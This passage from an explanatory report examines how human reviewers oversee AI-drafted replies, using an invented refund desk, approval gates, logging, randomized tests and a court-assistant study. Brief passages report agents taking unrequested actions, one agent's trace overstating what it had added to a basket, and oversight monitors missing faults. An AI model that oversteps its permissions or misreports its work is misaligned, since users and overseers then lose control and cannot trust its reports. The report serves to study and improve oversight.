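A system can ask reviewers less often if it sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that always blocks some actions, always allows others and sends the rest to a person. The refund pipeline could send requests for a photograph automatically, since a needless request does the shop little harm. It could block any payment above the price of the item and send other payments and refusals to the reviewer.

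Reviewers who are interrupted less often can make worse decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that tried to take 18 actions, seven of which the user hadn't asked for. People who approved each action separately saw 18 prompts and allowed 40 percent of the unrequested actions. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower.

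Most of those actions went ahead because people approved them when asked. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, putting off most of the decisions. They may have felt that setting the rules already protected them, but the study didn't test this. They felt no more or less in control than the other groups.

The desk could also use the model's uncertainty to decide when to interrupt. The same paper tested this with a classifier that sorted software tools by their consequences. Sending its low-confidence answers to a person reduced the share of forbidden tools it let through from 14 to 11 percent, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 percent. The classifier was confident about most of its mistakes, so those were not sent to a person.

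A separate monitor might find some of those confident mistakes but would miss many. Sun and colleagues tested their monitors on real coding sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. None of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures for these sessions, with or without the new method. This is another reason for the refund desk to keep a random sample of ordinary replies in the reviewer's queue.

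### Current products

Magentic-UI lets people edit the agent's plan before it starts, take over the browser while it works, and approve irreversible actions. The plan is its closest equivalent to a strategy label, but the agent writes it as free text instead of choosing it from a list.

Claude Code also presents plans for approval. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans run by default in auto mode, where a classifier reviews each action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Users can also write rules that forbid certain actions.

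*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several other approval screens. Devin, a coding agent, stops once for the user to approve its plan and again for a review of the finished code. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a developer offer three responses to a proposed action: approve, edit or reject. The refund desk could use these three responses almost unchanged, with "edit" opening the list of strategies.

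### What the record should contain

The auditor doesn't have to decide within a minute, so the record can hold far more than the screen:

| Field | Entry for the kettle | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The complaint, the order and the fact that there was no photograph | To judge the choice by the information available then |
| List version and options | Version 4, with three strategies and their definitions | To see which alternatives existed |
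| Selected label | "Offer a partial refund" | To compare the choice with the reply |
| Retrieved items and their versions | The teapot, toaster and kettle cases as they stood that day | To see the same precedents the model received |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model, instructions and settings | To find other replies with the same possible fault |
| Output | The €12 draft and the letter the customer received | To separate the model's words from the reviewer's edits |
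| Override and reason | "Ask for evidence", because the policy requires a photograph | To see who changed what, and why |

The record should include version numbers, which are easy to forget and hard to reconstruct later. Suppose the desk adds "offer a voucher" to its list in April. An auditor who checks a March complaint against the April list may wonder why the model didn't choose the voucher. If a clerk later corrects the toaster case, a link to the current file will show a decision that the model never received. The record should therefore contain the text the model received, or a link to a copy that nobody can change.

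The record should also include what the reviewer saw, when she opened the complaint, whether she opened the past cases, and any initial choice she made before the label appeared. Without these details, an auditor can't distinguish a reviewer who considered the precedents and agreed from one who never looked at them.

The model's own account can't replace a record of what happened. In one of Microsoft's pizza orders, the trace listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket contained two. For a refund, the desk should save the payment system's confirmation, not just the model's statement that it paid €12.

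Detailed records create a privacy risk because complaints contain names, addresses and sometimes photographs of people's homes. The desk should set a date for deleting the records and limit who can open them. It can keep the label, the versions and the override for longer, because counting strategies doesn't require the customer's name.

### What a replay can show

With these fields, an engineer can rerun the pipeline on the same complaint, past cases and instructions. The result may still differ, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Running the label step 20 times, rather than once, shows how consistent the model's choice is. If it chooses a partial refund all 20 times, the original choice was typical. If it chooses a partial refund 12 times and asks for evidence eight times, the model was nearly split between the two, and another customer with the same problem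 might have got a different answer.

The classifier of software tools shows how much this can depend on the case. The researcher picked ten difficult tools and ten clear ones and classified each ten times. Five of the difficult tools got different action labels on different runs, while every clear tool got the same label each time.

A record can be accurate even if a replay doesn't reproduce the original choice. If the model picks "decline and explain" for a certain complaint 10 percent of the time, there is about a 12 percent chance (0.9 to the 20th power) that 20 replays never produce it.

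An engineer can also remove the toaster case or reverse its recorded decision before replaying. This can't establish why the model offered €12 that day, because the same inputs might have led to a different offer.

Replay becomes much less useful once the provider retires the model, because a newer model can't show how the old one tended to handle a complaint, only how the desk would handle it now. A hosted model may also change while its name stays the same, so the desk should save the most specific version identifier the provider offers. It could also replay a few hundred complaints before each retirement and keep the results.

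Some steps don't depend on the model. With a saved copy of the files and the search program, an engineer can repeat the search exactly and find out whether a better precedent was available. She can also calculate whether the claim arrived within 30 days. Even if nobody can run the model again, the record still shows what the reviewer saw and what she changed.

### What totals reveal

Some faults don't show up in any single reply. A €12 offer for a cracked lid may look reasonable, and so may the next hundred offers like it. Only a count would show that the pipeline has almost stopped asking for photographs. With invented numbers:

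| Strategy | Clerks, before the pipeline | Pipeline, prompt version 7 | Pipeline, prompt version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a partial refund | 48% | 51% | 68% |
| Ask for evidence | 32% | 30% | 13% |
| Decline and explain | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| None of these | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Between versions 7 and 8 of the prompt, the share of complaints given a partial refund rose by 17 percentage points. At 2,000 complaints a day, that is 340 more refunds, which cost €4,080 a day at €12 each. The rise is too large to be chance, but a bad delivery of kettles might have caused it. To find out, the desk can run the same few hundred complaints through both versions. If version 8 still offers many more refunds, the prompt caused the rise.

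Totals can't show which of the extra refunds were mistakes. Version 7 may have asked honest customers for too many photographs. Experienced clerks would have to judge a sample of the complaints that the two versions decided differently.

The desk can look at its reviewers' behaviour in the same way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject, and checking the quality of a sample of reviews. It points out that if human approval is only a formality, the system is in practice more autonomous than officially described. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the work becomes more complex.

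They also warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work just to score well. If the desk rewards long reviews, a reviewer can leave a complaint open without reading it. Planting a few known errors in the queue is harder to game, but the desk needs to stop those replies before they reach a customer. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training.

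### Legal requirements

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise, people must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, guard against overreliance, and override or disregard the system. Neither article specifically requires strategy labels or retrieved examples.

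An online shop's refund desk probably wouldn't count as high-risk under the Act, but a pipeline that helps decide who gets a loan would. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so a company needs to check which date is in force.

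Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), revised in January 2026, explains when software that advises health professionals counts as a medical device. Under the law it interprets, such software stays outside device regulation only if, among other conditions, professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A citation that opens at the relevant passage could help a product meet this condition, but a strategy label alone would give professionals almost nothing to review.

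## How to test whether labels improve outcomes

A review screen can meet a legal requirement for human oversight without reducing the number of wrong refunds. To find out whether strategy labels and past cases reduce mistakes, the refund desk has to compare screens with and without them, using drafts whose quality it already knows.

### Why the easy measures fail

Asking the desk's reviewers whether they like the labels would not show whether the labels improve outcomes, because people can be satisfied with an explanation that contains no new information. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security payments in invented scenarios. Everyone saw the right answer after each choice. A third also read an explanation that reflected the rules behind the answer, a third read one with no new information, and a third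 read none. On a later test without help, people who had read the informative explanations made smaller errors than people who had read the uninformative ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied.

Trust ratings are also a poor measure of whether labels improve outcomes. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. Trust rose in the random-citation experiment, but the increase didn't show whether the answers were trustworthy.

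Approval rates measure what reviewers do, but they don't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Suppose 150 of 1,000 drafts are flawed and reviewers change 79 drafts. The approval rate is 92.1 percent whichever drafts they change, but the number of wrong replies sent could be anywhere from 71, if all 79 were flawed and the changes fix them, to 229, if all 79 were sound and the changes make them wrong. Override rates have the same weakness, and a screen without labels has no override rate for comparison.

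### Five arms

A better test randomly assigns reviewers to five groups that handle the same complaints in different ways. The desk uses old complaints so that mistakes can't reach a customer.

1. **Person alone.** Reviewers write replies from the complaint and the policy.
2. **AI alone.** The pipeline's drafts count as final.
3. **Output only.** Reviewers see the complaint and the draft.
4. **True labels.** Reviewers also see the strategy and the past cases that the pipeline recorded for that draft.
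5. **Sham labels.** Reviewers see a strategy and past cases from a different complaint.

"True" means only that the label belongs to the draft. The strategy may still be a bad choice.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Output only and AI alone | What the reviewer adds to the pipeline |
| Output only and person alone | What the draft adds to the reviewer |
| True labels and output only | The full effect of adding labels to the screen |
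| Sham labels and output only | The effect of having any label at all |
| True labels and sham labels | The effect of what the labels say |
| True labels and the better of person alone and AI alone | Whether combining the two is worthwhile |

Without the sham arm, the desk may credit the labels' content with a benefit that has another cause. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) re-analyses an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people who could see an AI's verdict judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Adding two similar reviews as examples raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, highlighting the words behind the verdict raised it by 10, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. These estimates are too imprecise to rank, but much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with the content. The AI was better at this task than the people, so anything that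 made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) built a sham control by pairing a forecast of household electricity use with an explanation written for another forecast. The judges were two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Adding a text raised their confidence regardless of its content, and even the real explanations didn't improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. Since the judges were models, the study shows how to build the control but not how people would respond to it.

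A convincing sham strategy label is harder to make. A reviewer who sees "decline and explain" above an offer of €12 will notice the mismatch and may stop reading the labels. Shuffling labels among complaints also produces some matches by chance. If 60 percent of drafts offer a partial refund, 25 percent ask for evidence and 15 percent decline, a shuffled label will name the draft's own strategy 44.5 percent of the time. The desk should leave those matches in, because if the labels were always wrong, reviewers could learn to rule out whatever strategy they named.

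A subtler sham shows the true strategy with past cases retrieved for another complaint that had the same strategy. The kettle reviewer would see "offer a partial refund" beside three cases about late deliveries. If she catches as many flaws with those cases as with the real ones about the teapot, the toaster and the leaking kettle, the content of the cases isn't helping her.

Every arm should use the same drafts. Palod and colleagues gave all their groups the same problems so that differences in difficulty couldn't explain the results. The desk should also test its own reviewers, since of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise and seven simulated the AI.

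*Human Trust in AI Search* includes a check on random assignment. The 2025 experiment assigned people to identical "baseline" and "variation" versions and found no significant difference between them. The desk could split its output-only arm the same way. A clear difference between the two halves would suggest a fault in the assignment or the records.

This test leaves out overrides so that reviewers in every arm judge the same text. If true labels help when reviewers can only read them, a second experiment can compare a read-only screen with one that also allows overrides.

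### A worked example

In this invented example, reviewers in each arm judge the same 1,000 drafts, of which 150 are flawed and 850 are sound. Reviewers repair every flawed draft they catch and spoil every sound draft they wrongly change.

| | AI alone | Output only | True labels | Sham labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts caught | 0 | 45 (30%) | 75 (50%) | 30 (20%) |
| Sound drafts wrongly changed | 0 | 34 (4%) | 34 (4%) | 17 (2%) |
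| **Final errors** | **150** | **139** | **109** | **137** |
| Approval rate | 100% | 92.1% | 89.1% | 95.3% |

The final errors are the flawed drafts that reviewers missed plus the sound ones they spoiled. With output only, there are 105 + 34 = 139. True labels prevent 30 of those errors, even though they lower the approval rate. Of the three screens, the one with sham labels has the highest approval rate, so a desk that chose a screen by its approval rate would pick it, even though reviewers catch the fewest flaws with it.

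Reviewers who see only the output spend nearly 17 hours, at a minute per draft, to reduce errors from 150 to 139. The table omits the person-alone arm, which could change the decision. If clerks who write their own replies make only 90 errors, even the screen with true labels is worse than having no pipeline.

The total number of errors can also mislead. Reviewers make 137 errors with sham labels and 139 with output only, but with sham labels they miss 15 more flaws and spoil 17 fewer sound drafts with needless changes. If a missed flaw costs €12 and a needless change costs €3, the errors cost €1,362 with output only, €1,002 with true labels and €1,491 with sham labels. The desk should therefore report missed flaws and needless changes separately.

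*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. The standard statistic for such tasks separates a reviewer's ability to tell flawed drafts from sound ones from her general readiness to object:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of flawed drafts the reviewer catches, *F* is the share of sound drafts she wrongly changes, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who objects to both kinds of draft at the same rate has a *d*′ of zero.

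In the example, *d*′ is 1.23 with output only, 1.21 with sham labels and 1.75 with true labels. The true labels improve reviewers' ability to tell flawed drafts from sound ones. The sham labels hardly change that ability but make reviewers less likely to object to any draft, as would be expected if the labels reassured them. Because *d*′ assumes that reviewers' suspicion of sound and flawed drafts follows two normal curves of equal width, the raw counts should be reported with it.

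### How many flawed drafts the test needs

Only flawed drafts provide evidence about the catch rate. To compare two catch rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p̄*, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80 percent power). For catch rates of 30 and 50 percent,

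$$n = \frac{(1.358 + 0.570)^2}{0.04} \approx 93$$

If 15 percent of drafts are flawed, the desk needs 620 drafts per arm to get 93 flawed ones.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more drafts. To distinguish the 30 percent catch rate when reviewers see only the output from the 20 percent rate when they also see sham labels, the test needs about 294 flawed drafts per arm, or 1,960 drafts in all. With 150 flawed drafts per arm, as in the worked example, the test would probably detect the benefit of true labels but would have only about an even chance of detecting the harm from sham ones.

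These figures also treat every judgment as independent. In practice, a careful reviewer catches many flaws and a hurried one misses many, so ten judgments from one person are worth less than one judgment from each of ten people. The usual correction multiplies *n* by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of flawed drafts per reviewer and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between reviewers. With ten flawed drafts each and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 93 becomes 177, so the desk needs about 18 reviewers per arm. Each would judge roughly 67 drafts, which takes a little over an hour.

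Making half of the test drafts flawed would save time. There is a case for including many flawed drafts, since Palod and colleagues note that every kind of explanation looks good when an AI is nearly always right. In that situation, people who trust every answer are usually right.

But the share of flawed drafts also affects how people judge them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones. When cancerous cells were more common, they missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms. A test with half the drafts flawed would therefore probably overstate how many flaws reviewers catch in their ordinary work. The main test should use the desk's real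 share of flawed drafts if it can include enough drafts.

### The best score the screen allows

Even with true labels, reviewers in the worked example miss half of the flawed drafts. They may be using the screen badly, or the screen may not contain enough information to identify those drafts.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these possibilities by calculating how well a perfectly rational person could do with the same information. Each reviewer first decides alone, then sees the AI's answer and chooses between her own answer and the AI's. Only cases where the two answers differ count towards her reliance on the AI.

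Suppose the reviewer and the pipeline disagree on 100 complaints, and one of them is right each time. The customer attached a photograph to 60 of the complaints, and the pipeline is right on 48 of those. The other 40 have no photograph, and the pipeline is right on only 10 of them.

| Score | How the reviewer chooses | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, *R*₀ | Always follows the pipeline | 58 |
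| Best attainable, *R* | Follows the pipeline only when there is a photograph | 48 + 30 = 78 |
| Best at the observed reliance, *R*ₘ | Follows the pipeline in 80 cases, including all 60 with a photograph | 48 + 5 + 15 = 68 |
| Observed, *B* | Follows the pipeline in 80 cases, but not the best 80 | 62 |

The baseline is whichever is better: always following the pipeline (58) or never following it (42). Good use of the information could add up to 20 right decisions, and the reviewers gain only four of them. The rest of the gap divides into two losses:

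$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} = \frac{78-68}{20} = 0.5$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0} = \frac{68-62}{20} = 0.3$$

Reliance loss occurs when reviewers follow the pipeline too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss occurs when they follow it in the wrong cases. The two losses need different remedies. Telling reviewers how often the pipeline is wrong might reduce reliance loss, while a prominent "no photograph attached" label might reduce discrimination loss.

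Under this approach, as under Fok and Weld's standard, reviewers aren't faulted for bad luck. Following the pipeline when there is a photograph counts as sensible even in the 12 cases where the pipeline is wrong.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used LSAT questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have achieved almost nothing.

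In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, even a perfectly rational person would have done only slightly better than the AI alone, so no screen could have shown much benefit from combining the two. The refund desk can use a small sample of reviewers' unaided decisions to check for the same limit before recruiting for the full experiment.

Estimating the best attainable score is difficult because no two complaints use the same words. If each complaint is treated as its own type, the calculation can match every complaint to its known right answer and produce a perfect score. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping similar cases and testing the groups on data they had set aside.

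Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the AI's answer can't improve the decisions of an ideal reader who already has both. This reader knows how every feature of a complaint relates to the right decision. A strategy label can therefore help only because real reviewers have limited time and knowledge. Past cases can supply some of the knowledge they lack by showing a new reviewer how the desk usually handles complaints about a cracked lid.

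### Planting errors in the queue

In live work, the desk doesn't know which drafts are flawed. It can plant drafts with known errors, called seeded errors, and count how many of those errors its reviewers catch.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose using seeded flaws to test the people who oversee AI agents. They cite two precedents in the United States. Airport security adds fictitious weapons to live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must test samples without being told the known results. For AI agents, they want to measure the share of seeded flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the people. To get the equivalent figure, a refund desk would need to insert its flawed drafts before the automatic policy check.

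The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the desk plants. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos and then saw an AI judge's scores, some of which the researchers had altered by two to four points on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the altered scores and 10 percent of the accurate ones. They spotted 29 percent of the two-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point errors, so a desk that plants only obvious errors could make its reviewers seem more careful than they are.

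Dong and colleagues also report that experts who spotted an error rarely revised their own scores. The experts had scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores, so those who rejected a false score had no reason to change their own. A refund reviewer who notices a flaw, however, must act on it, so the desk should record the reply she finally approves as well as whether she expressed doubt.

Planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all deletions of information. People may miss different kinds of errors, but a draft that doesn't ask for a needed photograph also gives them no wrong sentence to notice. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but a refund desk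 should, by also counting wrong changes to sound drafts.

The desk's own past mistakes are probably the best source of planted errors, since invented ones may not resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that artefacts make some of the weapons projected into airport X-ray images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Experienced clerks should also confirm that each planted draft is really flawed. Dong and colleagues discarded eight of the 34 scores they had altered because the errors didn't meet their criteria.

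Planting errors to measure reviewers' performance also changes that performance. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells among the test images from 20 to 50 percent. People then missed fewer cancerous cells in the real stream, where the share stayed at 20 percent. Every arm of the refund desk's test therefore needs the same rate of planted errors. Otherwise, the desk could mistake an effect of the planted errors for an effect of the labels.

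Secrecy is the main ethical difficulty. Reviewers who discover secret tests may reasonably feel that their employer has tricked them. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, people behave differently when they suspect a test, which probably makes the results look better than everyday performance. The desk can tell reviewers that the queue contains planted drafts, roughly how many and why, without identifying them. This inflates the results slightly but affects all arms alike.

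Airport screeners get immediate feedback when they detect a projected weapon, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and have to attend remedial training if their monthly score falls below a set standard. A refund desk should be cautious about requiring training based on individual scores, because a reviewer who catches half of all flaws will catch three or fewer of ten planted drafts 17 percent of the time. To compare screens, the desk only needs results for each whole arm, which are much more reliable than results for one person.

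### When the right answer comes late or never

The desk learns of some mistakes weeks after it replies. For example, the warehouse might receive the kettle and find no crack in its lid. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording how serious each defect is and whether someone found it during review, after review but before release, or after release. The desk should also follow every reply for the same length of time, perhaps 60 days. Otherwise the screen it introduced first will seem to cause more errors just because customers have had longer to report them.

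Complaints, however, mostly reveal underpayments, because customers who get too much money usually don't write back. If a label made reviewers more generous, complaints would fall and the screen would look like a success. The desk therefore needs an audit in which experienced clerks judge a random sample of final replies without knowing which screen the reviewer used.

Small audits can be very imprecise. In the worked example, reviewers who see true labels approve 891 drafts, 75 of which are flawed. If the desk audited a random tenth of the approved drafts, it would find seven or eight flawed ones on average, but could easily find five or ten. It would multiply that count by ten, so it could estimate anywhere from 50 to 100 missed flaws.

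Auditors also have to judge without the AI's help. In *EduPanel*, one researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. The experts' average error against those scores fell by 0.14 points after they saw the AI's assessments, but it fell by only 0.05 to 0.10 when measured against their own earlier consensus. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from the AI's influence on the reference scores.

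Experienced clerks may disagree on close calls, so three of them can each judge whether the final reply is acceptable. The desk can then report the results twice, first using only the drafts on which all three agree, and then using every draft, with two thirds of a point for a reply that two clerks accept. If true labels help under one rule but not the other, the desk should report that the benefit depends on how it treats disputed cases.

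A majority vote among auditors won't always give a better answer key. Epping and colleagues found that when individuals missed more than half of the rare cases, groups missed even more. If each auditor spots a subtle flaw 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three will spot it only 21.6 percent of the time. Besides more votes, auditors need more time and information than reviewers have.

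### Counting time and errors together

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that time saved means little unless researchers also report the errors that got through. He combines the two in a break-even cost, which is the cost per error at which a tool starts or stops being worthwhile. For a screen that is slower but more accurate,

$$\text{break-even cost} = \frac{\text{extra time per draft}}{\text{errors prevented per draft}}$$

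If true labels add eight seconds to each review and prevent 30 errors per 1,000 drafts, the shop spends 8/0.03, or about 267 seconds, of extra review time per error prevented. At €24 an hour, that time costs about €1.80, so the labels are worthwhile if an error costs the shop more than that. A wrongly paid €12 refund easily does. If the labels prevented only three errors per 1,000 drafts, each error would have to cost almost €18.

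A faster review is not necessarily a better one. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When the prompt gave the drafter's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. The experiment had no human reviewers, but a label that makes a draft look safer than it is could similarly make a person's review faster and less accurate.

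Lijo's mathematical model also predicts that when an AI improves, a sensible reviewer will check less and let through about the same share of errors, until the AI is good enough that checking isn't worthwhile. If the desk upgrades its AI halfway through a test, reviews could become faster for reasons unrelated to the labels, so the desk should keep the same AI until the test is over.

### Learning and fatigue

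An hour-long experiment measures how reviewers respond to labels that are new to them. After six weeks, they may have learned to use the labels well or stopped reading them.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that take this into account. The following catch rates for week six are invented:

| Labels in weeks 1 to 5 | Labels in week 6 | Flawed drafts caught in week 6 |
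|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30% |
| No | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% |
| Yes | No | 24% |

The immediate effect is the difference between people who see labels for the first time and people who have never seen them, which is 50 − 30 = +20 points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, which is 38 − 50 = −12 points. Their sum is the global effect of always having labels rather than never having them, which is 38 − 30 = +8 points. A short experiment would have measured the +20 points, two and a half times the benefit the desk still has in week six.

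The skilling effect compares reviewers who lose the labels with reviewers who never had them. Those who lose them catch 24 percent of flaws and the others catch 30 percent, an effect of −6 points. The desk would want to know this before an outage forces everyone back to the old screen. A negative habituation effect could mean that reviewers have started to accept whatever the label suggests, or that they have started to ignore labels. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which.

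Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose a design in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. A six-period version has 12 groups, so it needs at least 12 reviewers, and many more for reliable estimates. It is feasible for a call centre with 200 reviewers but not for a small refund desk.

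A small desk may prefer to show labels on a random half of each reviewer's drafts and compare her work on the two halves. This works only if seeing labels on some drafts doesn't change how she reviews the others. If the labels teach her to look for missing photographs, she will catch more flaws on the unlabelled drafts too, and the comparison will understate the benefit. She may also tire of the labels more slowly than someone who sees them on every draft. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results when people gradually become too trusting, learn to ignore the tool or get better at judging it. Their formal results assume a fixed algorithm that recommends a single decision, so they apply only roughly to a pipeline that writes text and changes every few months.

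### Introducing labels in a live product

The desk can begin with a silent deployment, in which the pipeline records the labels it would have shown while reviewers keep the old screen. Clerks can then check adherence and look for common labelling mistakes on current complaints without influencing any decision. The desk also gets a record of how often reviewers approve, edit and reject drafts before the labels appear. The five-arm test on old complaints can run at the same time.

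If true labels do well in that test, the desk can turn them on for a few randomly chosen reviewers. Volunteers, though easier to recruit, may be more careful or enthusiastic than their colleagues, which would make the labels look better than they are. Reviewers with and without labels should get the same mix of complaints, rate of planted errors and blind audits.

The remaining reviewers can then start using labels in random order, a few every two weeks. In week seven, the desk can compare reviewers who have used labels since week one with those who have just started and those still waiting. This reproduces part of Wang and Baiocchi's design with little extra work. Keeping some reviewers on the old screen for a few months also helps to separate the effect of labels from the effects of a Christmas rush or a bad batch of kettles.

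Before the first reviewer starts, the desk should write down which result would make it withdraw the labels, such as a catch rate on planted errors ten percentage points lower than with the old screen. It should also decide when to test the results. If the labels make no difference and the desk runs a separate test at the 5 percent level on each week's results for 12 weeks, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one test will show a difference.

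A new model or prompt can change both the drafts and the labels, so an old result may no longer apply. After each update, the desk can rerun just two of the five arms, true labels and output only. About a hundred drafts known to be flawed, or more if each reviewer judges several, would be enough to show whether a benefit as large as the one in the worked example remains.

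## What trials and deployments of whole systems found

Four research teams have studied complete systems that show an AI's suggestions to a person who can change them. None used all five arms, but the systems differ in what they show. A court assistant shows verdicts with quoted evidence, two tools offer strategies with suggested replies, and a crisis-line copilot shows only a finished draft.

### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

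When someone who is sued doesn't respond, a court can grant the other side a default judgment. Only 6 percent of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond, so court staff may be the only people who check the claim. They must verify more than a dozen legal requirements and spend about four minutes on each case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 percent had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

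The Default Assistant, which runs on GPT-4.1, divides seven requirements into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. For each question, the reviewer sees a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", a short explanation, and supporting quotations, which the assistant selects before writing the explanation. The reviewer can open the original page with the quotation highlighted, and then enters her own answer. The recommendations resemble intermediate labels, but they concern facts and don't name a strategy.

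The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes for each real case. They randomly assigned some students to use the assistant and gave the others only the case files. Both groups worked through the same checklist. The answer key was the majority view of three trained research assistants.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (the paper's abstract gives the gain as 6.0 percent, relative to the unaided students' accuracy). They also spent 25.9 percent less time on each requirement, or about 13 seconds less. Their confidence rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, which could be chance, so there is little sign that the assistant merely reassured them.

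The paper's figures for each requirement also show which kinds of error the assistant reduced. Each group made 1,428 judgments (204 case reviews with seven requirements each), and the published rates imply these counts:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |
| **All errors** | **167** | **91** |

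The students with the assistant were better at telling defects from sound requirements, with a *d*′ of about 2.6 compared with 1.9. But 68 of the 76 errors they avoided were objections to sound requirements.

Court staff seem to have the opposite problem of objecting too rarely. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these requirements, although six had defects that should have ruled out judgment. Staff therefore can't gain much from help that reduces objections. They need help catching defects, and the evidence that the assistant provides it is weaker. Students with the assistant caught eight more defects, but most of that gain came from a single requirement.

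The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages for a specific fact. Errors about the last payment date fell by 47 percent, and errors about the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt fell by 62 percent. The assistant hardly changed students' accuracy in judging whether the amounts requested matched the original complaint, which they could check in a few known places. This fits the cost-benefit account of checking, since a quotation saves more effort when the fact is hard to find.

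Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but relied on it too much in some cases, accepting wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students had answered correctly. The gains from following correct recommendations outweighed these losses.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the quotations, because no group saw the recommendations without them. Seeing only "Not Satisfied" might have prompted students to look again and helped them just as much. Worledge and colleagues describe a more direct comparison by Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30 percent without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This gives some reason to think that pointing to the evidence matters, although the task was different.

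The students were also new to this work, had more than twice the usual time and used the assistant for only one session. Experienced staff might use it better, or might stop opening the quotations after a few weeks. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which could show how use of the assistant changes over time.

### Strategies for maths tutors

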